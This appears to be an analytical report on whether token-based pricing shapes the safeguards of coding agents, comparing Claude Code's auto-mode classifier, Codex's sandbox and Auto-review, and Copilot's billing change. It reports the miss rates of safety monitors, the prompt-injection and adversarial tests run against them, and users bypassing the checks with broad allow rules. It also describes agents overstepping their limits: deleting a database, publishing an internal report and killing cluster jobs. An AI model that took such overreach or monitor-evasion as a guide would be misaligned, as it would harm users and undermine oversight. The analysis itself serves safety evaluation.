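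Flat-rate sellers have a similar temptation, since each check costs them *cs*. Levine argues that such a seller profits by using as few tokens as it can while keeping quality just high enough to retain the customer. As evidence, he cites users' complaints that Claude Code sometimes writes thorough solutions and sometimes the bare minimum. Models vary from run to run for many reasons, so the complaints do not establish that pricing is the cause. Kilo's *The AI Pricing Bait-and-Switch* also accuses flat-rate sellers of fighting heavy use to protect their margins, though Kilo is a competitor that favours usage-based pricing. IPVM's *Why We Think Passing AI Token Costs to Customers is the Wrong Call* gives a flat-rate seller's more favourable view. IPVM pays the token bill itself, so it has a direct reason to remove waste, and its team began by repairing faults in prompt caching.

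A flat-rate seller has a reason to save tokens. This favours code, the more reliable safeguard, where code can do the job, but it favours having no safeguard where only a model can judge what the user meant. Per-token billing reverses both incentives for the seller but gives the buyer a reason to switch the check off. The seller's incentive matters more if the check is on by default and few customers change the setting, while customers' wish to save money matters more if they have to turn it on themselves. Default settings are therefore better evidence of how pricing affects safety than a list of available features.

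Buyers' concern about cost can also push sellers towards deterministic controls. Analysys Mason's *AI bill shock* criticises metered AI products for lacking the hard stop of a prepaid phone, which loses service when the balance reaches zero. Microsoft, which bills customers by the token, has published free code that adds such a stop. Its TokenOps system keeps a running total for each agent run, switches to a cheaper model or shorter prompt as the budget runs low, and refuses further calls when it runs out. No model takes part in the enforcement, because Microsoft does not want "the thing being governed deciding whether to stop itself".

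In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014, a fall of 78.9%. The share of runs that finished within budget rose from 67% to 96%, although Microsoft did not measure whether their answers were correct. TokenOps limits spending and does not prevent harms such as deleted databases. It still fits the argument poorly, because Microsoft gave away a deterministic control that directly reduces the number of tokens customers buy. However, publishing optional code costs a seller less revenue than turning it on for everyone would.

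### Evidence that billing by the token can be exploited

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) is the most developed study of how a per-token seller could exploit its customers. In its model, the seller generates an answer and then reports a list of tokens, and the customer pays a fixed price for each. The seller's profit is that payment minus the cost of generating the answer and preparing any false report. The customer can read the answer but cannot see how the model divided it into tokens. The word "Damascus", for example, might be two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus") or four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). A seller that generated two and reported four would double the charge for the word, and the customer would see the same text.

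An obvious defence is to make the seller publish the probability the model gave each token, since an unnatural split would usually look improbable. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, but a dishonest seller doesn't need the longest one. Their algorithm splits a few tokens, checks once whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it is not. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts, with the model set to produce unusually varied text. With a small Llama model, it overcharged customers by up to 11.2% under the loosest of three plausibility standards and by 0.28% under the strictest. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the algorithm over a wide range of profit margins.

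They propose charging by the character. They prove that when the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its parts, only a price that depends on the characters alone leaves the seller no reason to misreport. A seller can keep its average margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. Some answers would become more profitable and others less, but a seller of the small Llama model with a 20% margin would still make money on 92.4% of answers.

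The study shows that a seller has a motive to inflate the count when customers cannot verify the billing unit, and that doing so is technically easy. It does not show that any seller does this, and it does not test safety design. Its remedy, charging by the character, would not affect the choice of safeguards either. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy does not stop a seller from making its model more verbose. A check that reads 10,000 tokens also reads roughly 40,000 characters, so a seller charging by the character would earn about the same from it.

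Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for a different practice, in which the seller secretly makes the model write longer answers but counts the tokens correctly. They audited 15 third-party services that offer access to OpenAI's models, and seven behaved as if something were lengthening the output. They stress that this does not prove intent, since they could not see how the services were configured. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that existing audits of hidden tokens can be defeated because they rely on evidence the seller controls.

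### Observations that would support or weaken the argument

Since a customer's bill cannot reveal why a seller chose a safeguard, the evidence has to come from default settings, prices and the dates on which either changed. Several observations would support the argument:

- A seller that earns a margin on tokens turns on a model-based check by default and leaves off a deterministic control that could do the same job.
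- The seller's defaults differ between per-token and flat-rate customers of the same product, or change soon after its billing does. This would be the strongest evidence, because the product and the risks stay the same while the incentive changes.
- After an incident that code could have prevented, the seller adds instructions or billed checks and no blocking rule.
- The seller charges its full margin on safety tokens and does not show them separately on the bill.

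Other observations would weaken it:

- A per-token seller turns on a sandbox or blocking rules by default, especially ones that shorten sessions. A sandbox that lengthens them is weaker evidence, because it may also increase sales.
- The seller absorbs the cost of its checks, moves them to a cheaper model or uses code to reduce how often they run.
- Sellers that charge a flat rate or per result rely on instructions and model-based checks just as heavily. Convenience would then be a better explanation than billing.
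- Customers turn off checks to save money while the seller recommends keeping them on.

A model-based check that judges what a user meant is not evidence for or against this argument, because no deterministic control could replace it. A safeguard in a product whose seller earns no margin on tokens is not evidence either.

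## Claude Code: a safety check that was billed and then made free

Claude Code is close to the best available test of the argument, because flat-rate and per-token customers run the same program. In August and September 2026, Anthropic changed the price of its model-based check and the default setting for new sessions, on different dates for the two groups. Throughout, customers could also use a free sandbox that adds almost no tokens.

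### A free sandbox and a billed check

Claude Code's original safeguard was to ask the user before most commands and file changes. Asking uses no tokens, but people stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were approving 93% of them by March 2026, and some avoided them with an option that skips every permission check.

Anthropic first responded with a sandbox, which it released as free, open-source software in October 2025. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without approval, which cut approval requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use. A year later, customers still had to turn the sandbox on themselves.

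The second answer was auto mode, in which a model-based check takes over most approvals. Anthropic launched it as a preview for the Team plan on March 24, 2026, and planned to extend it to Enterprise and API customers within days. It did not reach the flat-rate Pro plan until the week covered by Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and it became generally available on July 10.

The check's tokens counted as usage, so per-token customers paid for them and flat-rate customers reached their limits sooner. Anthropic told customers to expect at most "a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". In the $2.30 example session, a mostly cached check of 40 actions added 14% to the cost.

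Anthropic designed the check to use few tokens, even while it was charging for them. Ordinary code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without any review. Shell commands, web requests and actions through outside services go to the check, which works in two stages:

1. A model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and writes a single token that allows or blocks the next action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
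2. If the first stage blocks the action, the model reads the same text again, reasons about it at length and gives a final answer. Nearly all of this input comes from the cache.

Reasoning about every action would have cost far more in output tokens. Anthropic kept the input short to save money, but also because the check did worse on a test of overreaching behaviour when it was also given the agent's own explanations and the results of its actions.

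### Two price cuts and two new defaults

Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team customers for the check on August 7, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On August 14, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on those plans. Manual approval remained the default for Enterprise plans, API keys and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers there who chose auto mode still paid for the check. Anthropic said it was giving administrators time to review the change. It planned to work with its cloud partners to extend both the free check and the new default to everyone within about a month.

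Anthropic's September documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists the resulting defaults. The table compares them with Anthropic's documented defaults for late November and gives the date the charge ended.

| How the customer runs Claude Code | Default on September 23 | Default in late November | Charge for the check ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Team plan | Auto | Auto | August 7 |
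| Enterprise plan or Anthropic API key | Manual | Auto | September 19 |
| Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud | Manual | Auto | September 19 |
| Scripts and other runs with no user present | Manual | Manual | Depends on the account |

The sources conflict on whether the charge ended on September 19. A user's online note, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, says that version 2.1.278 ended it that day, but according to the documentation of September 23, checks count toward token usage on Enterprise plans, API accounts and cloud platforms.

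The note is right about the normal case. Anthropic (2026) records in the Claude Code changelog that on September 19 the check moved to its servers by default for all of these customers, and that the server version "does not charge for classifier overhead". The November documentation still contains the sentence about token usage, but Anthropic now qualifies it by explaining that there are no separate calls to count where the server reviews actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

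Claude Code can still fall back to sending separate requests if a company's own network gateway interferes with the server's review or a cloud region does not yet support it. The program shows a notice when it does this, and customers who pay by the token are billed for the requests. A customer who turns the server review off also goes back to paying. On November 6, Anthropic removed the automatic fallback for many customers who use such a gateway or have turned off usage reporting. For them, Claude Code now asks the user about an action that the server cannot check, or refuses it.

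The September list of defaults was still correct on the day, unlike the sentence about billing. Anthropic made auto mode the default on the cloud platforms on September 25 and on every remaining plan on September 28. These defaults apply to sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, and only if neither the user nor an administrator has chosen another setting. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

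Runs with no user present also start in manual mode. Because nobody can give approval, Claude Code denies each action that needs it unless the customer has allowed the action in advance, for example with a permission rule. On September 29, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some of these runs, mainly on cloud platforms, but it reversed the change on October 16.

In an October 22 update, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for their organisations. That promise concerns the apps, since auto mode had already been the default in Claude Code on Enterprise plans for more than three weeks.

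### Why Enterprise and API customers waited

For six weeks, auto mode was the default only on plans where Anthropic paid for the safety check. If Anthropic had wanted to sell as many checks as possible, it would have turned auto mode on first for the customers who paid for each one.

Billing may still have caused the delay in another way, because customers object to charges they did not ask for. The dates fit this explanation well. Anthropic ended the charge seven days before it changed the default on Pro, Max and Team plans, six days before it did so on the cloud platforms, and nine days before it did so for Enterprise and API customers. Apart from the fallback, no group had the check on by default while paying for it.

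Billing explains the timing less well for Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code*, a customer who uses up an Enterprise seat's allowance gets a message that the limit has been reached, much as on a Team plan. If billing alone had set the dates, Enterprise seats with included usage should have changed in August. But the changelog also mentions usage-based Enterprise seats, so Anthropic may have preferred one date for the whole plan.

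Anthropic's stated reason for the delay, that administrators needed time, only partly explains it. A large company might not want a new default at a week's notice, but Team plans also have administrators, and they got only a week. Developers working alone with an API key have no administrator and still had to wait. The stated reason also doesn't explain the price, since administrators hardly need time to review a price cut. Enterprise and API customers who had chosen auto mode kept paying for the check for 43 days after Anthropic made it free for everyone else.

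Working with cloud partners accounts for part of the wait. Customers on those platforms pay through their cloud account, so Anthropic could not easily change the bill alone. There were also signs of technical trouble. On September 15, according to Anthropic, the check on the three cloud platforms went back to running as separate requests "for now", and the server version returned four days later. Neither factor explains why customers who buy directly from Anthropic had to wait.

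For those customers, the server version itself may be the better explanation. Anthropic lists version 2.1.278 as the first in which terminal sessions on Enterprise plans and API accounts could use it, and the charge ended with that release. Once the review was part of the session's own requests, there were no separate requests to bill. Anthropic could presumably have stopped billing for the separate requests sooner, since it stopped counting them for flat-rate customers in August. A wish to sell checks can explain little more than the extra revenue from these six weeks, which came only from customers who had turned on the check themselves.

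### How well the check works

Whatever its price, the check is useful only if it stops unsafe actions. Anthropic published results from several tests, most of which it ran or paid for.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
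| A dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | A research vendor hired by Anthropic | Testers caught 13.6%; the check blocked 89% of the same commands |
| Customer sessions flagged for safety review, May to June | Anthropic, with a model as grader | Serious harm nobody had asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual ones |
| Artificial attacks added to coding sessions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Missed 12% before improvements and 7% after |
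| 720 prompt injection attempts on each model | Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic | None succeeded in auto mode |

The first two results, from March, compare the check with and without its second stage. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed only 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second stage, which uses reasoning, cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through. At that false-alarm rate, a customer whose sessions each contain 40 reviewed actions would see a harmless one blocked about once every six sessions. Claude usually finds another way to continue, so a false alarm tends to result in a retry.

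The 17% comes from nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These 52 actions are still the most realistic in the table, because agents attempted them in employees' real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. Anthropic calls the check a clear improvement for people who skip all approvals, and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

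The August study tested how carefully people review approval requests. Testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run whatever the tester answered. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's catch rate did not change with session length. The check blocked the command in 800 cases where the tester had approved it, and the tester caught it in six cases where the check allowed it.

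The testers probably did worse than real users would, because they were working in an artificial project and had no database or customers to lose, although they did know that the vendor was evaluating them. The commands were also obvious, which makes the 89% figure less impressive. Still, Anthropic's count in August found that real users approve 97% of requests, and low stakes alone can't explain the wide gap between the check's results and the testers'.

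The customer sessions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Anthropic looked only at sessions its own systems had flagged. Customers had also chosen between the two modes, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company in Britain, spent two weeks testing the check with attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It shared some with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic improved the check, it did better on the withheld attacks, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught.

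Trajectory Labs' result is mainly due to the models themselves. With all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of its attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the check had almost no attacks left to stop.

These tests show that the check is better than an inattentive person, which is a good reason to replace manual approval, but none of them compared it with a sandbox or a blocking rule. Anthropic also describes three actions that the check stopped inside the company. Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. It tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. If somebody had set them up in advance,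 a blocked address would have stopped the first action, and credentials with fewer rights could have stopped the other two.

### The case against relying on the sandbox, and the advice to use hard limits

Anthropic's main objection to relying on the sandbox is that it has to be set up in advance. In March, Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance". Each new capability needs its own configuration, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A programmer who has to add an address every time the agent downloads a library may well switch the sandbox off.

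The sandbox also has gaps that would make it an awkward default. In September it ran on macOS, Linux and the Linux environment inside Windows, but not on Windows itself. It limits what shell commands can reach, but Anthropic says those commands can still delete the agent's working folder. The check also reviews actions that involve no shell command, such as messages to another agent.

Anthropic made this case while charging for the alternative, which is a reason for some suspicion, but it also made the opposite case. In its 2026 account of how it contains its agents, it favours hard limits on what an agent can reach, and in its documentation it tells customers not to depend on the check where a rule must always hold. If a user tells Claude in conversation not to push any code, the check will block attempts to push. But the check finds that instruction by rereading the session each time, and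 the instruction can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users who need "a hard guarantee" to add a deny rule instead.

Deny rules work in every mode, even the one that skips all other approvals. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code applies them, along with "ask" rules, before an action reaches the safety check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, use auto mode with deny rules that block the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it.

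The check's "hard denies" are easily confused with deny rules. In August, Anthropic described hard denies as a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the check is designed never to approve. Customers can add actions to this category, but a model still has to recognise that an action belongs in it, whereas a deny rule requires no such judgement.

Many customers used permission rules to weaken their protection. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered general-purpose programs such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything, so applying them consistently gave little protection. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

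Auto mode suspends the broadest of these "allow" rules until the customer leaves the mode. While Anthropic charged for the check, suspending the rules led to more billed reviews, which a seller of tokens would want. It also improved safety, because the rules would otherwise have exempted the most powerful commands from any review. Anthropic kept suspending the rules after it stopped charging, which suggests that safety alone was a sufficient reason.

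The product has since moved towards combining review by a model with enforcement by code. Since September 14, a sandboxed command in auto mode can list the network addresses it needs. The check reviews the list with the command, and the sandbox then lets that command reach only those addresses. The customer no longer has to configure each address by hand, which removes much of the upkeep Anthropic had complained about. The program also makes fewer separate requests to the check, because code compares each connection with the approved list.

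Anthropic also stopped using the model to decide whether Claude could delete critical folders, such as the user's home directory. The check made this decision in the September documentation. In the November documentation, ordinary code recognises these deletions and prompts the user instead. If nobody answers within two minutes, the code blocks the deletion. Anthropic warns that this code can miss some commands and does not replace a sandbox.

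### Whether the incentive explains the product

Anthropic earns a margin on tokens, yet it made the check the default only after it began covering the cost itself. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. The two groups of customers had different defaults for six weeks, which would normally be the strongest evidence of a pricing motive, but the difference was in the opposite direction from the one such a motive would produce.

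Giving the check away can still be profitable if it leads to longer runs. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). If their token use rises by the same proportion, and serving tokens costs half their price as before, the $2.30 session would earn an extra 29 cents after serving costs under per-token billing. The mostly cached check would cost 16 cents. But people who choose auto mode may already be heavier users. Under these assumptions, Anthropic loses money on the free check if auto mode itself raises usage by less than 14%.

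On a flat-rate plan, the same increase would cost Anthropic 29 cents on top of the 16, at least until the customer reached a limit. Anthropic still turned the check on there first. It may have hoped that satisfied customers would stay or move to a larger plan. According to Anthropic, Pro and Max customers can also pay for usage credits to continue past their limits. Anthropic would have these ordinary commercial motives for adding any safeguard that let the agent run unattended, whether or not it used tokens.

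The sandbox would serve the same motives, and it costs Anthropic almost nothing to provide. While Anthropic billed for the check, it had a financial reason to leave the sandbox off. Making the check free removed that reason, and Anthropic could then have saved money by letting the sandbox handle more cases. The sandbox was off by default both before and after the change, which upkeep and broken network access explain better than token revenue does.

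On September 23, after Anthropic had begun paying for the check, it extended the server's review to shell commands that only read information and to commands inside the sandbox. One would expect a seller that bears the cost to check less, but the server version is probably cheaper to run because it shares the session's own requests, so the extension may have cost Anthropic little.

The default for runs with no user present also counts against the argument. Customers who run scripts with an API key pay by the token, and the scripts can run all day, so a billed check would bring in good revenue. Claude Code instead refuses any action the customer has not allowed in advance, which can end a job early and reduce the bill.

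The critics have a stronger case about the change in Anthropic's advice. When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. By September, it listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an additional layer of defence. For customers who follow this advice, a model-based check has replaced a deterministic control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but a customer who accepts the defaults and writes no rules gets neither a sandbox nor a human reviewer. The check was free on every plan by September, so token revenue is a poor explanation for the change. Anthropic more likely changed its advice because the check works without any setup, which would appeal just as much to a seller that charged nothing for tokens.

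## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox in a metered product

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has roughly the opposite defaults to Claude Code. Its sandbox is on from the start, and its model-based check is optional. OpenAI has the same financial reason as Anthropic to prefer safeguards that consume tokens. In April 2026 it switched from charging for Codex by the message to charging by the token, which allows a comparison of the defaults before and after.

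### What Codex can do by default

Codex can edit files and run commands in the workspace, which is the folder where the user starts it plus a few temporary folders. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system stops it from writing anywhere else, and the commands it runs have no network access. Codex asks the user for permission when a task requires writing outside the workspace or using the network.

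These settings are for folders under version control, which keeps a history of saved changes. For other folders, Codex recommends read-only access. The history is read-only even inside the workspace, so Codex can delete the files it is working on but needs approval to change the history the user could restore them from. For web searches, Codex uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which gives attackers fewer chances to feed it hostile instructions.

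Codex can also run on OpenAI's computers. The setup stage has network access so that it can install the software a job needs. OpenAI then removes any stored passwords and keys, and the agent works offline unless the customer has turned on internet access.

Under Codex's local defaults, the command that deleted PocketOS's database would have needed someone's approval to run, because it used curl to contact the cloud provider over the network.

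The Codex sandbox came later to Windows, which still had none in September 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*. OpenAI labelled an early Windows version experimental and warned that the sandbox could not protect folders that any user of the computer can change.

### From messages to tokens

According to UI Bakery's *OpenAI Codex Pricing 2026*, OpenAI changed how it bills for Codex on April 2 for Plus, Pro, Business and new Enterprise plans, and on April 23 for existing Enterprise plans. Before the change, OpenAI published an average number of credits per message and warned that actual use varied with task size. It now sets separate credit prices for input, cached input and output tokens.

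OpenAI's rate card gives both old and new prices for the same model because a few Enterprise customers are still on the old system. With GPT-6.2 Sol, a message uses about 4 credits on average under the old system. Under the new one, a million input tokens use 50 credits, a million cached input tokens use 2.5, and a million output tokens use 250. The earlier example session of 100 calls would therefore use about 28 credits. The dollar prices in Willison (2026), *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, make a credit worth 4 cents, so that session would cost about $1.10. A session of about 20 calls would use 4 credits, about the same as an average message under the old system.

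If one message started the whole 100-call session and OpenAI charged the average, the customer would pay for about a seventh of the tokens, and OpenAI would bear the cost of any extra model-based check. Under the new system, the customer pays for all the tokens, including those used by any billed check.

That applies fully only to customers who buy credits or pay for API use, because Plus, Pro and Business subscribers first use up an allowance included in their fixed fee.

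### The defaults before and after April

According to the March 11 version of OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, network access was off by default and a sandbox typically limited Codex to the workspace. The June documentation describes these defaults in the same words. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) recorded the same network setting a week before the price change. By September, Codex still started in the workspace sandbox and sent approval requests to the user, according to OpenAI's Chinese-language help page *权限* ("Permissions").

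The changes that followed mostly made the sandbox stricter. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of August, OpenAI had made the Linux and Windows sandboxes fail closed, so they block access to forbidden paths that they might otherwise have allowed. OpenAI had also removed a shortcut that many scripts used to run Codex without approval prompts.

OpenAI made one change in the opposite direction. It retired a setting that made Codex request approval before running any command not known to be safe, and now suggests read-only mode to people who want tight limits.

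On November 18, OpenAI fixed a fault in the Codex sandbox that let child threads (the separate lines of work that a session starts) lose their sandbox restrictions, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### Auto-review

OpenAI's *Auto-review is a new mode that lets Codex work longer* (2026) announced the model-based check on April 23. It answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user, and it leaves the sandbox as it was. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains the process:

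1. Codex works inside the sandbox, and no model reviews what it does there.
2. When Codex wants to cross the boundary, for instance to use the network or edit a file elsewhere, it sends a request to a second agent.
3. The second agent reads a shortened record of the session, including messages and tool results but not Codex's hidden reasoning, and approves or refuses the request.
4. After a refusal, Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. Ordinary code ends its turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

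OpenAI built Auto-review because people were bypassing the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users switched to Full Access, a mode with neither a sandbox nor approvals. A sizable minority within OpenAI had written rules allowing every command that began with "python". Many Claude Code users had written similar rules.

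Ten thousand actions from OpenAI's own use illustrate the division of work between the sandbox and auto-review. The sandbox handled 9,280 without a review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

At that rate, the 100-call session would need about seven reviews. If each review read 10,000 uncached tokens at GPT-6.2 Sol's price, the seven would use 3.5 credits and raise the bill by about 13%. Reviewing all 100 actions would use 50 credits, nearly twice as many as the session itself. OpenAI also tells customers with too many routine reviews to "fix the boundary first" by adding the folders they need to the sandbox or writing narrow permission rules. Following this advice would reduce the number of billed reviews, so OpenAI is probably not trying to profit from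 them.

In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions. It refused 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile instructions to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When the test also covered destructive deletions and data tampering, it refused 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor. People and models trying to break the check also misled it into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they do not expect systems of this kind to offer deterministic guarantees.

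In June, OpenAI warned that Auto-review's extra model calls could add to a customer's usage. By October, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* listed the checks as free and outside the plan's limits for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account. The exemption does not mention customers who use an API key, so they presumably still pay. Auto-review remained optional after it became free. In the desktop app, a user has to enable it in the settings and then select it.

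| Date in 2026 | Billing | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | By the message | Sandbox on, network off, user approves exceptions |
| April 2 | By the token for most plans | Same defaults |
| April 23 | By the token for existing Enterprise plans | Auto-review released as an option |
| June | Reviews can count as usage | Same defaults |
| End of August | By the token | Stricter sandbox on Linux and Windows |
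| October | Reviews free with a ChatGPT account | Auto-review still optional |

### A correction that customers could not check

On November 25, OpenAI told Codex subscribers by email that some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had "used less of your allowance than intended". It had corrected the count, so subscribers might reach their limits sooner for the same price. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, points out that the email gave no figures. A day later, Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*, reported that allowances would run out 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol. An allowance that had covered ten Astra tasks would cover about seven. OpenAI gave subscribers an extra reset of their limits as compensation.

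The models had been out for eight days. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had promised that the models would use fewer output tokens, "so you can get more done within your usage limits". Subscribers could not tell how much of the extra work they got done was due to the better models and how much to the undercount.

The error shows that OpenAI can change how much work a subscription buys without changing the price, and that subscribers have to trust its explanation. It is not evidence that OpenAI inflates its bills, because the error cost the company money. In a forum post titled *Abnormal Codex Pro weekly usage metering after allowance refresh*, one subscriber described using about 70% of a weekly allowance within two days, when the allowance had previously lasted the week through several thousand exchanges. Support staff suggested checking the browser and the dashboard, but neither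 could show whether OpenAI's servers had counted correctly.

Business customers can check more. OpenAI's *Governance* describes a service that reports each user's credits along with input, cached and output tokens. A company that used a single model could multiply those tokens by the published rates and compare the result with the credits charged. This would catch an error in the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Beyond rate limits* sets the goal of being "rigorously accurate and auditable when tracking credit consumption", but customers cannot audit the token counts, which come from OpenAI.

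Even an itemised count can confuse customers. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer reports that in a month with 12,092 turns overall, Auto-review accounted for far more turns than the models their company had selected. The customer could not tell whether the company was paying for the Auto-review turns. The chart did at least list them separately, which a seller trying to hide the cost of its safeguards would avoid.

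Customers can test the sandbox themselves. Codex includes a command that runs any program under the sandbox's restrictions, so a user can try to write to a forbidden folder and see whether the attempt fails.

### What the sandbox does to the argument

OpenAI kept Codex's sandbox, a deterministic control, on by default after it began billing by the token. It left the model-based check off by default, both while the check could add to usage and after it became free. This contradicts the strongest form of the argument, that a company selling tokens will not turn on a deterministic control by default if it could sell a model-based check instead.

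The sandbox also means OpenAI sells fewer tokens when nobody is watching the agent. If 7.2% of actions need approval, as in OpenAI's example, an unattended session gets through about 14 actions on average before it must wait for a person. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions often make long background sessions impossible. OpenAI would sell more tokens with Full Access, which removes the interruptions. It would also sell more by turning on Auto-review for everybody, even at no charge, because Auto-review cuts the number of stops roughly 200-fold.

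The timing of the default limits what it shows about OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI chose it while charging by the message and bearing more of the cost of extra tokens, so a sandbox suited its finances better than a check that used tokens. After April, it only had to leave the default in place, and customers would have noticed if it had turned the sandbox off. The later repairs are better evidence of its priorities because they took engineers' time and brought in no token revenue.

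The main new safeguard OpenAI added after the price change was a model-based check, which replaced a person's approval, not the sandbox. It arrived on the day existing Enterprise customers moved to token billing, but OpenAI evaluated it on internal sessions from March, which suggests that work on it began before the new prices took effect.

OpenAI also had good reasons for the sandbox that were unrelated to billing. Codex runs on programmers' own computers with their permissions, so a single bad command could damage far more than the project. Because OpenAI asks for that much access, it also has to protect its reputation for security. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the configuration for its own staff, which requires the sandbox, restricts the network and turns on Auto-review. OpenAI earns nothing from the tokens its employees use, so it presumably chose this combination because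 it works.

Product history probably explains more of the difference between Codex and Claude Code than billing does. Anthropic began by asking users to approve most commands, later added an optional sandbox, and then made a model-based check the default. OpenAI already had a sandbox and asked for approval mainly when a command needed to go outside it, so it needed a model to check only those commands. Both companies sell tokens from their own models to subscribers and per-token customers, so their incentives are too similar to account for opposite defaults.

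## GitHub Copilot: the change to usage-based billing in June 2026

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and review code, began billing for its coding assistant Copilot by the token on June 1, 2026, two months after OpenAI did the same with Codex. GitHub's changelog lists the date of each new safeguard and often its price, which allows a more detailed comparison. If billing shapes safeguards, GitHub should have preferred safeguards that save tokens while it paid for each extra token, and ones that use more tokens from June onward.

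### From requests to credits

Until June 2026, Copilot plans included a monthly allowance of "premium requests". The $10 Pro plan came with 300, according to anintent's *VS Code 1.118's Token Cuts Make Copilot's Billing Switch a Harder Sell*. Subscribers who ran out could continue with a cheaper model. A short question and an instruction that kept an agent running for hours could each count as one request. GitHub (2026) gave this as its reason for the change, saying it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" of heavy use and no longer considered that sustainable.

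Plans now include AI Credits, worth one cent each, which GitHub deducts for input, cached and output tokens at each model's published API rates. Subscription prices stayed the same, and each plan includes credits worth its monthly price: $10 for Pro, $39 for Pro+, $19 for a Business seat and $39 for an Enterprise seat. A bonus for individual plans brings Pro's total credits to $15, according to vibecodehq's *GitHub Copilot Adds a $100/Month Max Plan, Flex Allotments, and Severity Labels*. Code completions and next edit suggestions, which propose code as the programmer types, remain unmetered on paid plans. Subscribers who run out of credits can no longer fall back on a cheaper model.

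The 100-call session from earlier sections costs about $2.30 with Claude Opus 5.5. If GitHub's rate for that model matches Anthropic's, the session uses 230 credits, and $10 of credits covers four such sessions. Under the old system, a single instruction could start the whole session and use one request, worth about 3 cents of the subscription. Some models counted as more than one request, but even at ten requests per instruction, the Pro allowance would have covered 30 sessions. *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026* (Chen, 2026) puts the cost of a chat session with a premium model at about 21 credits under the new system.

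A mostly cached safety check of 40 actions would add 32 credits to the agent session. Before June, a check that ran within a single request would have cost the subscriber nothing, and GitHub would have paid for it.

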